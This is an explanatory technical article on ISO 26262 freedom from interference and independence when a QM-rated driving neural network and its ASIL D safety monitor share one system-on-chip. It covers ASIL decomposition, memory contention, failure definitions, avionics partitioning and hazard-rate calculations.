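# Freedom from interference between neural networks and safety monitors on shared hardware

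## Why a neural network and its safety monitor share a chip

Automated cars and mobile robots increasingly rely on a large neural network, a program that has learned its behaviour from data, to interpret their surroundings and choose a path. A much smaller program, the monitor, checks each path the network proposes against a few physical limits and can stop the machine. Engineers can verify the monitor to the level required for brakes and steering, but they have no comparable method for the network, so the safety argument relies on the monitor. It also relies on an assumption about the hardware, because the two programs often run on one chip and share its memory and power supply. If the network can crash, corrupt or delay the monitor, the protection against the network's errors is lost. A fault in something both programs depend on can also remove that protection. "Freedom from interference"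 means, roughly, that no failure spreads from one program to the other, while "independence" also requires that no single cause defeats both.

### Integrity levels

For cars, the rules come from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Ward (2024), in *Developments in ISO 26262*, traces malfunctions to two root causes: random hardware faults, such as a memory cell that wears out, and systematic defects, such as a programming error in every copy of the product. ISO 26262 applies when a network causes its monitor to fail, whereas a network that misjudges a scene while every part works as designed falls mostly under a companion standard, ISO 21448. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force. Ward expected a third edition in late 2027, and in March 2026 ISO's new vocabulary part was still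 at the preparatory stage.

The standard grades risk by automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Analysts rate each hazard in a given driving situation by severity (how bad the possible injuries are, S1 to S3), exposure (how often the car is in that situation, E1 to E4), and controllability (how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm, C1 to C3). A table then gives the level, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM, for "quality management".

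The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center applied this procedure to an automated lane-centering system for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. One of its cases is a Level 3 car, which drives itself under some conditions and may hand control back to the driver. The car steers too far at medium speed on an undivided highway and meets oncoming traffic. The hazard is rated ASIL D because the injuries may be fatal (S3), cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in that driving situation (E4), and a driver who has stopped watching the road can do little (C3). All five hazards in the study were rated D for Levels 3 to 5, and also for Level 2 systems whose driver may have stopped paying attention. With an attentive driver, four of the five were only B. The D ratings partly reflect a choice by the analysts, who found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability for automated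 vehicles and took the most conservative class for Levels 4 and 5, though it is hard to see what other class would fit a car without a steering wheel.

An ASIL sets how rigorously engineers must develop whatever it is assigned to. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which looks at machine learning under the first edition of the standard, gives examples of this rigour, including testing techniques and types of documentation. Every requirement derived from a safety goal, the top-level requirement that addresses a hazard, inherits that goal's ASIL. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest ASIL among them.

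QM means that developers owe "no more than the normal quality management process", as *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) puts it. The vocabulary part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) notes in its definition of ASIL that QM is not an ASIL, so it is not a fifth and lowest grade. QM comes with no safety evidence, and anyone who analyses a system that contains QM software has to allow for that software doing the wrong thing at the worst time.

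### A network at QM behind a monitor at D

Driving networks are rated QM because the methods for the higher levels do not suit them. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspection and formal methods cannot determine whether a trained model fulfils its safety requirements. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) adds a difficulty with the software around the model. Networks usually run on Linux with many third-party libraries and frameworks such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, whose developers did not follow safety-related programming practices.

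The usual remedy is an old one, the Simplex architecture, which control engineers first devised for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. An untrusted, high-performance controller runs the machine while a monitor watches the state of the system. When that state nears a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple, safe controller. Nesti and colleagues built this with a neural network as the untrusted controller, on a single AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip, and tested it on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. The fallback worked in both, but they did not test it on a car in traffic. The arrangement is also called a safety cage or, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Doer/Checker/Fallback. A related commercial design is already on sale. The driving software that NVIDIA supplies for the Mercedes-Benz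 CLA pairs an end-to-end AI stack with a parallel "classical safety stack", though the announcement does not specify whether the two stacks share a chip.

ISO 26262 formalises this division of labour as ASIL decomposition. Engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, each able to satisfy the original by itself, and assign them to sufficiently independent elements (the standard's word for any part of a system, hardware or software). They may then lower the ASIL of the parts. In the standard's notation, the level before the bracket is the one the element must now meet, and the letter inside the bracket is the ASIL of the safety goal. For example, an ASIL D requirement may split into D(D) for the monitor, which carries the whole requirement, and QM(D) for the network, which carries none of it.

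Decomposition has three limits, two of which ISO put in the notes to its 2018 definition. One note says that decomposition does not apply to the requirements on random hardware failures. It relaxes the requirements for preventing design mistakes, but the safety goal still sets the permitted rate of hardware failure. FS Micro, a functional-safety consultancy, gives the example of a microcontroller with a QM(D) requirement, which counts as QM for systematic failures and as ASIL D for random ones. Engineers therefore cannot use the network's QM label to justify weaker random-failure requirements for the chip it runs on. The other note says that confirmation measures, which are the reviews, audits and assessments that check the safety work, also stay at the level of the safety goal.

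Most importantly, the network and the monitor must be sufficiently independent. If they are not, both redundant requirements keep the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). The network would then have to meet ASIL D again, and its developers have no workable method for doing that. The benefit of the monitor therefore depends on showing that the network cannot cause it to fail.

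A second condition, unrelated to the chip, is that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component. Otherwise, Skoglund and colleagues warn, the component keeps some safety requirements of its own. In their case study, a network estimates the charge left in a car battery, and a monitor with access to voltage and temperature blocks the estimate when thermal runaway threatens. The monitor prevents the worst outcome but does not handle other faults, such as an estimate that sticks at a plausible value. The network therefore kept the safety requirements for those faults and needed safety evidence.

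### Why makers put both on one chip

The simplest way to keep two programs apart is to give each its own computer, and cars used to be built roughly that way. Mauser, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) describe vehicles with more than 100 electronic control units, each tied to its own hardware, in *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles*. Carmakers are now moving these functions onto a few powerful central computers, with zonal controllers that each connect to the sensors and actuators in one region of the car. This puts QM software and software of every ASIL on the same machine, which engineers call a mixed-criticality system.

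A neural network and its safety monitor share a chip partly to save money and weight, since fewer control units need fewer housings and less cable. NXP (2026) says its S32N7 processor can cut total cost of ownership by up to 20%, mostly by removing dozens of hardware modules. That figure is a vendor's upper bound and includes gains in software. Small robots and drones have tighter limits on size, weight and power, and Nesti and colleagues reject separate platforms because duplicated hardware does not suit machines with such limits.

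Data traffic is another reason to put the network and its monitor on one chip. In a distributed design, sensor data passes through gateways, and *From Code to Road* (2026) identifies the resulting load as a source of bandwidth and latency problems. Programs on the same chip can read the data in place. According to NXP's Concer, quoted in All About Circuits, the S32N7 gives developers "zero-copy access", and they need not negotiate bandwidth with the networking team. This is useful for a monitor, which has to see the network's proposal quickly and often. However, the network can also disturb the monitor through the memory they share.

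Large models add a reason of their own, the need for one big, fast pool of memory. DRIVE AGX Thor, the current flagship of NVIDIA for cars, combines 14 Arm processor cores with a Blackwell graphics processor and a memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second. The developer kit has 64 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA offers software to run language models and vision-language models on it inside the vehicle, among them the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With 4 bits per parameter, the weights of that model take up about 4 gigabytes, and the processor has to read nearly all of them for each word fragment it generates. At full bandwidth one such pass takes

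4 GB ÷ 273 GB/s ≈ 15 ms.

For those 15 milliseconds, a model running at full speed could use all the memory bandwidth the chip can sustain. Putting the monitor on a second chip would keep it from competing with the model for that bandwidth, but the maker would have to pay for the second chip's memory, its power supply and a fast link.

Not all central chips are built around a large neural network. The S32N7, due in production vehicles from 2027, has 20 Arm cores and hosts eight vehicle domains, but Peddie (2026), in *NXP puts AI at the vehicle core*, calls its neural processing unit modest. NXP advertises a data backbone through which carmakers can add newer AI silicon later. Thor is closer to the case of a driving network and its monitor sharing one die. NVIDIA says it developed Thor for ASIL D, but that claim is about the chip and doesn't establish how a carmaker's own mix of programs will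 behave on it.

### What the two programs share

Such a chip is a system-on-chip (SoC), which combines processor cores, accelerators, interconnect and memory controllers on one piece of silicon. In *Heterogeneous MPSoCs for Mixed Criticality Systems*, Hassan (2017) lists interconnects, on-chip caches and external memory as the resources the processing units compete for. When a core needs data, it first checks its small private caches, then the last-level cache, a larger store that several cores share. If neither holds the data, the request crosses the interconnect to a memory controller, which queues it for DRAM, the main memory outside the processor die. DRAM is divided into banks, each of which serves its requests one at a time. The accelerator's requests end up in the same queues, usually in far greater numbers.

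| Part of the chip | What the network does with it | What the monitor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | Prepares inputs and launches work for the accelerator, on its own cores | Runs its checks, on cores that the designers set aside |
| Accelerator (GPU or NPU) | Runs nearly all its arithmetic | Nothing, in the simplest design |
| Last-level cache | Fills it with images and intermediate results | Keeps recent radar data and limits there |
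| Interconnect, memory controllers, DRAM | Streams weights and sensor data | Fetches the proposal and whatever the cache has lost |
| Power supply, clocks, package | Draws large, abrupt currents and produces most of the heat | Needs a steady voltage, a correct clock and a tolerable temperature |

On some chips, the accelerator also goes through the last-level cache. On some, the monitor has a safety island, a small reserved area with its own cores and often its own clock and power supply. Dedicated cores are the easiest separation to arrange, but they don't address the items in the lower rows of the table.

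### A running example

Consider an example with illustrative figures, in which a QM network on a car's GPU proposes a trajectory. Every 10 ms, an ASIL D monitor on two processor cores checks the current proposal against the distances that the radar reports, and commands braking if the trajectory would bring the car too close to an obstacle. When the monitor runs alone on the chip, each check takes 3 ms, of which 1.2 ms is spent waiting for DRAM and 1.8 ms on everything else. This leaves 7 ms to spare in every period, which may not be enough when the network competes for memory.

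The warning about failure modes also applies to this monitor, which can catch a path that leads into a truck but not one that runs a red light at an empty crossing. The split into D(D) and QM(D) therefore covers only the requirement to keep clear of obstacles that the radar detects, and the system needs another safeguard against running red lights.

When the monitor intervenes, it has to bring the car to a safe state, which ISO 26262 defines as an operating mode without unreasonable risk. This can be normal operation, a degraded mode or "off". The possible safe states in the study for NHTSA include steering to the side of the road and, when all redundant elements have failed, slowing to a stop in the lane with the hazard lights on. Stopping in a lane is dangerous, but the analysts preferred it to letting a faulty system keep driving at speed. "Off" is seldom a safe state for an automated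 car. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) observes that the standard was written mainly for fail-silent functions, which become safe when a detected fault switches them off, whereas an automated vehicle has to keep operating. In the example, someone or something must still command the brakes. If the monitor only stops sending signals, the network stays in control unless the brake controller is designed to stop the car when those signals cease.

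How quickly all this must happen depends on the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. Detection and reaction both have to fit inside it. In the example, a bad trajectory may arrive just after the monitor has read a good one. The next check then starts up to 10 ms later and takes 3 ms, so the condition is

10 ms + 3 ms + time for the brakes to bring the car to safety ≤ fault-tolerant time interval.

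At 90 km/h the car covers about 33 cm in those 13 ms. If the network slows the monitor so that a check takes the full 10 ms, the delay before the brake command grows to 20 ms and the car travels half a metre. Whether that is tolerable depends on the fault tolerant time interval, which runs from the fault to the start of the hazardous event. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can record when a fault occurs, but they currently rely on subjective judgement to say when the hazardous event begins.

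## What freedom from interference and independence mean

If the network delays the monitor past its deadline, most people would say the network has interfered with it. Engineers disagree about whether ISO 26262's definition of freedom from interference covers that case, because the definition uses narrower terms, such as "fault" and "failure".

### From fault to dependent failure

A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail. It may first produce an error, which is a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one. The element fails when it loses some or all of its ability "to perform a function as required", in the wording of Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a help page for a safety-analysis tool. Suppose a particle strike flips one bit in the monitor's stored minimum distance (the fault), changing it from 35 metres to 3 metres (the error). The monitor then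 approves a path that ends just behind a truck (the failure).

Partial loss counts as failure, so a monitor with a deadline has failed if it gives correct answers too late. Failure to perform "as required" also covers more than failure to perform "as specified", since an element can follow its specification exactly and still fail because the specification was wrong. A failure does not have to be dangerous. exida, a functional-safety consultancy, gives the example of software that outputs a wrong vehicle speed after an arithmetic overflow, which is a failure regardless of how the rest of the car uses that speed.

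In a cascading failure, the failure of one element causes another to fail. In a common cause failure, a single event directly causes several elements to fail. ISO added the word "directly" to the 2011 definition in its 2018 edition. Without it, a bug that crashes the network, whose crash then brings down the monitor, would fit both definitions, because both failures have the same root cause. The 2018 edition also extends cascading failures to elements of different items, an item being the system to which a carmaker applies the standard. A failure that spreads from the driving computer to the brakes therefore counts even if the carmaker treats them as separate items. A cascade can also end in a common cause failure. For example, a network crash might lock up the memory controller, and the monitor and the braking software would then lose access to their memory at once.

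The standard defines a common mode failure as one event making several elements fail in the same manner. ISO's example is a system that compares two temperature sensors and reports a fault when they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors go wrong together but their readings stay less than 5 °C apart, the system reports no fault. A network and its monitor do different jobs, so a shared cause can defeat both without making them fail in the same manner. For example, the network could choose a bad path while the monitor gives no warning.

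Cascading and common cause failures together make up the dependent failures, which the standard defines by probability. If N is a failure of the network in a given hour and M a failure of the monitor in the same hour, the two are independent when

P(N and M) = P(N) × P(M).

The network and the monitor are dependent when multiplying their separate probabilities of failing in a given hour gives the wrong probability that both fail in that hour. The usual danger is that the monitor is much more likely to fail in the hours when the network fails, so the product is too low and the pair looks safer than it is.

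### Two properties and a confusing word

Freedom from interference is the absence of cascading failures between elements that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement. Independence is the absence of any dependent failures with that consequence, so it covers common causes as well. Independent elements are always free from interference, but elements that are free from interference may still share a cause of failure. (The standard also uses "independence" for the organisational separation of people, such as a developer and an assessor.)

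exida's explanation has "safety goal" where the definition has "safety requirement", and for a monitor the difference matters. Suppose the network freezes the monitor for ten minutes on an empty road. The car hits nothing, and someone could argue that the safety goal survived. The monitor's own requirement, to check a path every 10 ms, did not.

Part 9 of the standard covers decomposition, coexistence and dependent failures in separate clauses. Under the coexistence clause, sub-elements with different ASILs inside one element must all meet the highest ASIL among them, unless engineers can show that the lower-rated ones do not interfere with the higher-rated ones. In the 2011 edition, "interference" in this clause means a cascading failure that starts in a sub-element with a lower ASIL, or none, and makes one with a higher ASIL fail, violating a safety requirement. The definition of freedom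 from interference does not depend on ASIL, so the term does not just mean the absence of this kind of interference. exida suggests "ASIL Up Level Interference" as a clearer name for what the clause describes.

The following events on a shared chip show how far the terms differ.

| Event | "Interference" in the coexistence clause | Freedom from interference | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network crashes and overwrites the monitor's distance limits | Yes | Broken | Broken |
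| The network crashes and the monitor loses its debugging log | No | Intact | Intact |
| A dip in the supply voltage stops both | No | Intact | Broken |
| ASIL D braking software corrupts the ASIL D monitor | No | Broken | Broken |
| The network works correctly but takes so much memory bandwidth that the monitor is late | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

Elements can be free from interference and still have cascading failures between them, as exida confirms, provided those failures cannot violate a safety requirement. For example, losing a debugging log is a cascading failure, but no safety requirement depends on the log.

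A voltage dip that stops both programs does not break freedom from interference, because neither program's failure causes the other's. It does break independence if the car then drives on with nobody in control. If a separate brake controller brings the car to a safe state whenever the chip stops sending output, the dip violates no safety requirement, so independence holds. A shallower dip could be worse, because it might corrupt both the path and the check while the two programs keep running.

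Engineers disagree about how much protection elements of equal ASIL need from each other. The Analog Devices blog post *Freedom from Interference* compares a video chip that serves two ASIL B cameras with one that serves an ASIL camera and a QM parking camera. It treats freedom from interference as less important for the two ASIL B cameras, because the chip detects any fault in its ASIL-rated parts and starts a transition to a safe state. That argument is reasonable for hardware faults that the diagnostics can detect, but it doesn't cover software design errors. Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999) recommends separating aircraft programs even when developers have assured all of them to the same level. Developers find it much harder to show that a program has no unintended effects on others than to show that it does its own job. Sharing hardware also creates paths between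 programs that developers may not have considered when assuring each one.

Decomposition can also produce equal levels, as when an ASIL D requirement is split into B(D) and B(D). Neither element has a lower ASIL than the other, so neither can be a source of "interference", but decomposition still requires the two to be independent.

### A network that works and still starves the monitor

In the running example, the monitor misses its 10 ms deadline once its waits for DRAM grow from 1.2 ms to more than 8.2 ms. A network with no fault could contribute to these longer waits just by reading its weights.

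David Haworth, who developed operating-system kernels at the automotive software company Elektrobit, raised this kind of case on a system-safety mailing list. A cascading failure begins when an element fails, meaning that it loses the ability to perform a function. Haworth (2017) pointed out in *A question about ISO26262* that an element can make another fail "while still continuing to perform its own function flawlessly". If the definition is read literally, there is no cascade because the first element never failed, so the two elements count as free from interference even though the monitor has missed its deadline.

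Rae (2017) replied in the same thread that the problem disappears if failure means being unable to meet requirements, including safety requirements. The phrase "as required" allows this reading, but someone still has to write the requirement. If the monitor can meet its deadline only if the network stays below a certain memory bandwidth, that limit is a safety requirement at ASIL D, and the network's developers cannot meet it at that level. Engineers have to enforce the limit with something they can develop to ASIL D, such as a hardware regulator.

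Thomas (2017) reached much the same conclusion on practical grounds. Thomas did not dispute that an element that swamps another has failed, but thought it generally impractical to assess everything every element might do. Engineers would instead have to protect the critical functions through the architecture, for example with separate processors or a high-integrity scheduler and supervisor. This is the most useful reply for a neural network, whose software is too large for anyone to list its possible behaviours. An architectural limit works the same way whether or not the network is faulty, so engineers need not decide whether it has "failed".

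Ward (2017) expected the second edition, then still a draft, to give more guidance on dependent failure initiators, the root causes that can make elements fail together. Ward believed this guidance would cover elements that disturb others while operating normally, for instance through a timing conflict. But the 2018 definition of a cascading failure still starts with the failure of an element, so Haworth's objection to the wording stands.

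That definition allows the root cause to lie outside the element that fails first, so analysts can avoid the objection by treating the network's traffic as the outside cause and the memory system as the first element to fail, because it no longer delivers the monitor's data in the required time. The analysis then covers the starvation, though strictly as a cascade from the memory system to the monitor.

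### Which property the running example needs

The argument that freedom from interference is enough without independence relies on how the two programs divide the work. The network carries none of the requirement to keep clear of obstacles, so a bad path violates no safety requirement as long as the monitor catches it. The network can therefore do harm only by impairing the monitor, and freedom from interference rules that out. A supply dip would also stop the monitor, but it would do so even if the monitor had the chip to itself, so the engineers have to deal with it in the monitor's own safety analysis. On this view, the network is just a lower-rated element on the same chip, and the coexistence clause is enough. *Independence and Non-interference* (Leeman, Degoul and Chaussis, 2009), written while ISO 26262 was still in preparation, likewise held that the absence of interference allows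 elements of different criticality to coexist.

The car hits an obstacle only if the network proposes a bad path and the monitor lets it through. A single event can cause both failures by corrupting the path and stopping the monitor, even if neither program has affected the other. Common causes therefore matter as much as cascades, which is the argument for requiring independence. Leeman and colleagues held that independence is needed particularly between a function and the safety mechanism that guards it. The independence condition for decomposition also supports this argument.

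Engineers can decide which argument applies by asking whether losing both elements is worse than losing the monitor alone. For a music player on the same chip, freedom from interference is enough, because losing the monitor is equally dangerous whether or not the music is playing. For a driving network, losing both is worse. The car stays on a safe path without its monitor as long as the network is right, but an event that disables the monitor and also makes the network wrong can cause a collision. The network in the example steers the car, and its QM(D) rating comes from decomposition, so the carmaker must show independence and cannot offer only the evidence for coexistence.

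A defender of the weaker property still has a good reply. Since the network is only QM, the analysis could simply assume that it is always wrong. The probability of a joint failure can never exceed that of a monitor failure:

P(N and M) ≤ P(M).

If the monitor's probability of failure, P(M), is low enough by itself, it doesn't matter how the network's failures relate to the monitor's. But P(M) has to include every way the monitor can fail, including causes it shares with the network, such as a supply dip or a starved memory bus. The shared supply and the shared memory controller would also have to meet the monitor's ASIL.

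### Separate computers as the yardstick

Aircraft designers faced a similar problem when they began to move functions such as the autopilot and flight management from separate computers onto shared ones. They call the mechanisms that keep such functions apart partitioning. Rushby's "Gold Standard" for partitioning is that a partitioned system should contain faults just as effectively as an idealised system in which every partition has its own processor and peripherals, and dedicated lines carry all communication between partitions.

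Nobody can test software on that ideal system because it is imaginary, so Rushby gives an alternative, which he credits to engineers at Collins, an avionics maker. It requires that the behaviour and performance of software in one partition be unaffected by the software in the others. Developers can then test a program on the real machine with the other partitions empty, and expect it to run identically once they are full. The alternative fits isolated programs best. A monitor has to read the network's path, so "unaffected" needs an exception for intended messages. The original version already allows for these messages through its dedicated lines.

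Both versions apply whether or not the disturbing program has failed, so Haworth's network, which works correctly but uses too much of a shared resource, violates both. Rushby's requirement for separation in time covers the rate, latency and jitter of access to a shared resource. Partitioning in time usually means giving programs time slices that do not overlap, and Rapita Systems, which sells timing-analysis tools, considers this well understood on a single core. But a network on a GPU and a monitor on its own processor cores run at the same time, so dividing up processor time does not divide their access to memory.

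Rushby's alternative is also stricter than freedom from interference because it has no exemption for harmless effects. *Partitioning and Protection*, Rushby's slides for a later workshop session, presents a distinction from CAST-2, a position paper by aviation certification authorities. Component X is "strictly protected" from Y if no behaviour of Y affects the operation of X, and "safely protected" if no behaviour of Y affects the safety properties of X. Suppose the monitor's check has a 10 ms deadline and takes 3 ms alone but 8 ms beside a busy neural network. The monitor is not strictly protected, but it still meets its deadline, so in this respect it is safely protected. Safe protection is close to what ISO 26262 seems to intend by freedom from interference, and it avoids Haworth's objection because it covers any behaviour, not only failure.

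Rushby does not require partitioning to protect against failure of the shared processor, because each function would be just as vulnerable to that failure on a processor of its own. This is true of each function separately, but failure of a shared processor always disables the network and the monitor together, whereas two separate processors would rarely fail at the same instant. Rushby's remedy is to replicate functions across several processors. His criterion for partitioning therefore demands more than freedom from interference but still falls short of independence.

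He also argues that even if a system can tolerate losing all the functions that share a processor, a malfunction can do more damage than a simple loss. The Phobos 1 spacecraft was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. A monitor that keeps reporting "all clear" from overwritten data is more dangerous than one that stops, because a brake controller can detect when the reports stop.

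ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. The software part of IEC 61508 includes Annex F, "Techniques for achieving non-interference between software elements on a single computer". CEI (2011), the Italian edition, marks the annex as informative, meaning that it offers guidance and sets no requirements. The annex deals with coupling between programs, so it concerns freedom from interference rather than independence. Ladkin (2013), in *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, notes that elsewhere IEC 61508 requires non-interference from pre-existing software used in the same system, and an impact analysis to establish it. A driving network built on PyTorch and Linux uses a great deal of such software. Ladkin also asks how anyone establishes that the analysis is a good one.

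### Noninterference in computer security

Computer security has a similarly named property, noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced to describe systems that keep secrets. A system has this property if removing the inputs of users at a "high" security level from any input sequence never changes the outputs that "low" users receive. Low users therefore can't learn anything from their outputs about what the high users did.

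This resembles Rushby's alternative standard but is meant to stop information from leaking. In an example Rushby gives, two programs take turns on a processor and use the same scratch memory, and each starts afresh on its turn. Developers have verified that each works correctly whatever the memory contains at the start, so neither can harm the other through that memory. This arrangement is acceptable for safety but not for security, because one program could read what the other left behind.

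Remedies for security and safety can also conflict. Programs can pass secrets by varying the timing of events, and security engineers often respond by adding random delays until the channel carries less than about 10 bits per second. Those delays would make a monitor with a 10 ms deadline more likely to miss it.

Noninterference would also be the wrong property to prove for a network and its monitor, because information has to flow between them. The basic property concerns only whether the network can influence the monitor, so it doesn't distinguish between the network proposing a path and overwriting a distance limit. Security theorists can allow for the proposed path by modelling the message buffer as a third component, with flows from network to buffer and from buffer to monitor but none directly between the two programs, though Rushby finds this artificial. Di Vito (1999), in *A Model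 of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics*, instead built a formal model for aircraft programs that routinely cooperate, which excludes only interference that their designers did not intend.

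## How rarely a network failure may take the monitor with it

No chip separates two programs perfectly, so engineers have to decide how much coupling between the network and the monitor they can accept. A short calculation gives a rough limit, which is low.

### The hazard rate

Suppose the network needs stopping r times per hour on average. Let c be the chance that the event behind such a failure also disables the monitor, and let p be the chance that the monitor is out of action at that moment for an unrelated reason. The unrelated reason matters only when the event itself has spared the monitor, so the hazard rate, at which dangerous paths get through, is

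h = r[c + (1 − c)p].

When both chances are small, this is close to r(c + p). If c is zero, it reduces to rp, the product rule for independent failures. The formula assumes that a working monitor catches every failure counted in r, so r excludes errors that the monitor in the running example cannot catch, such as driving through a red light.

If r is 0.01 per hour, or one failure in every hundred hours of driving, and the target is 10⁻⁸ hazardous events per hour, the bracket must stay below 10⁻⁶. The monitor may therefore be missing in only one in a million network failures. If c is 10⁻³, the hazard rate is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times the target, and improving p cannot make up for it. For a million cars that each drive an hour a day, the target allows about four hazardous events a year, whereas c = 10⁻³ produces ten a day.

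The 10⁻⁸ figure comes from ISO 26262's limit for ASIL D, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives as 10 FIT, or 10 failures in a billion hours. The limit for ASIL B and C is 100 FIT. These limits cover only random hardware failures. According to *SISSA* (2024), ISO 26262 treats systematic failures, which include software defects, as hard to quantify with probabilities. The 10⁻⁸ figure is therefore used here as an illustration, not a requirement on the network's or the monitor's software.

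*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that learned components should have numerical targets because some systematic faults probably remain in them and engineers can estimate how often those faults become active. That is a good reason to measure r. Measuring c is much harder, since a car with r = 0.01 per hour would have to drive for 100 million hours to produce a million network failures.

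The limit on c depends heavily on r and on the target. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) allows at most one uncontrolled drone crash in 10⁷ flight hours. Its model requires the monitor to cover more than 99.91% of flight-critical faults, so the monitor may miss about nine in 10,000. The formula above gives much the same answer for a fault rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, which the paper assumes for one flight-control channel. The car's network needs stopping a hundred times as often and its target is ten times as strict, so its limit is about a thousand times tighter. The drone figure is theoretical, as the design has not yet been built in hardware.

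### Which failures reach the monitor

A single value of c hides large differences between failures. When a network mistakes a parked van for open road, it usually does the same arithmetic and reads the same weights as when it gets the scene right, so the mistake doesn't affect the monitor. But if the network's software overloads the memory system, it may delay the monitor just when the car needs it.

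| Failure | Effect on what the two programs share | Likely c |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong path from a normal computation | None | Near zero |
| Corrupted arithmetic inside the accelerator | Usually none | Near zero |
| Runaway memory traffic | The monitor waits longer for its data | Large, unless hardware limits the traffic |
| Hung accelerator or driver | Locks or queues may stay blocked | Large if the monitor waits for either |
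| Driver crash that brings down the operating system | Every program under that system stops | Near one if the monitor is among them |

Hardware faults can fall into either group. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of permanent faults in the logic of a data-centre GPU, focusing on cases where the GPU gave wrong results without signalling an error. Only about 1% of these corruptions produced infinities or "not a number" values, which software can easily reject. The rest looked like ordinary numbers, so a monitor would have to judge the path itself, but the fault would not stop it from doing so. An uncorrectable memory error is more disruptive. On NVIDIA's A100 GPU it forces a reset, according to *Story of Two GPUs* (2025). The A100 has its own memory, whereas the GPU in the running example shares DRAM with the monitor, so engineers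 need to know what else a reset would interrupt.

The value of c also depends on where the monitor runs. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026), a tool for choosing safety architectures, counts a checker as covering random hardware faults in the core of the program it checks only if the checker runs on a different core. If both run on the same core, a fault that stops the core stops both, so c = 1 for that fault.

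The c in the formula is the average over all these failures, weighted by how often each occurs:

c = (r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + …) / r.

A rare kind of failure can therefore account for most of the hazard rate. Suppose 99 in 100 network failures are wrong paths with c = 0, and the other is a hang or crash, which disables the monitor one time in 100. The average c is then 10⁻⁴, and the hazard rate is 100 times the target. Making the network more accurate would barely reduce the hazard rate, because nearly all of it comes from the hangs and crashes.

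### When a crowded scene raises both error and load

A wrong path alone does not disturb the monitor, but the scene that causes the mistake may also give the network more work. On a crowded street, for example, people hide one another, which makes them harder to detect, and each person the network finds adds work for the software that tracks people and predicts their movements.

The evidence on errors is fairly strong. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists detectors from 2018 to 2022 whose average miss rates were 9% to 11% on a standard set of pedestrians and 33% to 53% on heavily hidden ones. In a newer test, reported in *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026), the detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of visible ones. These are misses in single images, and most would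 not lead to a dangerous path. When Feifel and colleagues made their own detectors as sensitive as necessary, the detectors missed at most 0.29% of clearly visible pedestrians close to the car.

Load also tends to rise with the number of objects. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) timed laser-based obstacle detection in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. Apollo averaged 8.5 frames per second overall, compared with an estimated 10.5 when it detected fewer than five obstacles. For Autoware, the figures were 7.8 and 9.7. The data included few very dense scenes, with more than 50 obstacles in under 0.3% of Apollo's frames, so they provide little evidence about load in the most crowded scenes.

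Much of the variation in inference time arises outside the neural network itself. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, ran several detectors on an NVIDIA Jetson board. Two of them first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region. For these two, the time spent on post-processing, which turns raw output into a list of objects, had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of objects. Post-processing usually ran on the processor cores, not the GPU, so on a shared chip the extra work may run on cores that share a last-level cache with the monitor.

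*COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023) reports a similar pattern in Apollo. The neural networks' running time stayed fairly steady, but in heavy traffic prediction took 1.5 times as long and planning 1.8 times as long. Dangerous scenes also left less time to react. In simulation, a car following another at 20 km/h had 622 ms to respond to sudden braking 10 metres ahead, while a car at 25 km/h had 160 ms to respond when a hidden obstacle emerged 4 metres ahead.

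Load can also raise r directly, because a late path may be as dangerous as a wrong one. In the simulations of *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), cars completed at least 92% of their routes with up to 100 ms of added delay, but crashed on 83% to 100% of routes at 200 ms. Large models have trouble meeting even much looser deadlines. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that one driving model on a real vehicle missed a 1.2-second deadline in a fifth of its control steps.

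The link between error and load has exceptions. On the Jetson board, YOLOv3, which detects objects in a single pass, took about as long on city streets as on open roads. Simulated heavy rain made two other networks faster because they found fewer candidate objects and lanes, even though rain presumably makes them miss more. A crowd could have the same effect if the detector merges neighbouring people into one blob, as a baseline model tended to do in *DensePed-Lite* (2026).

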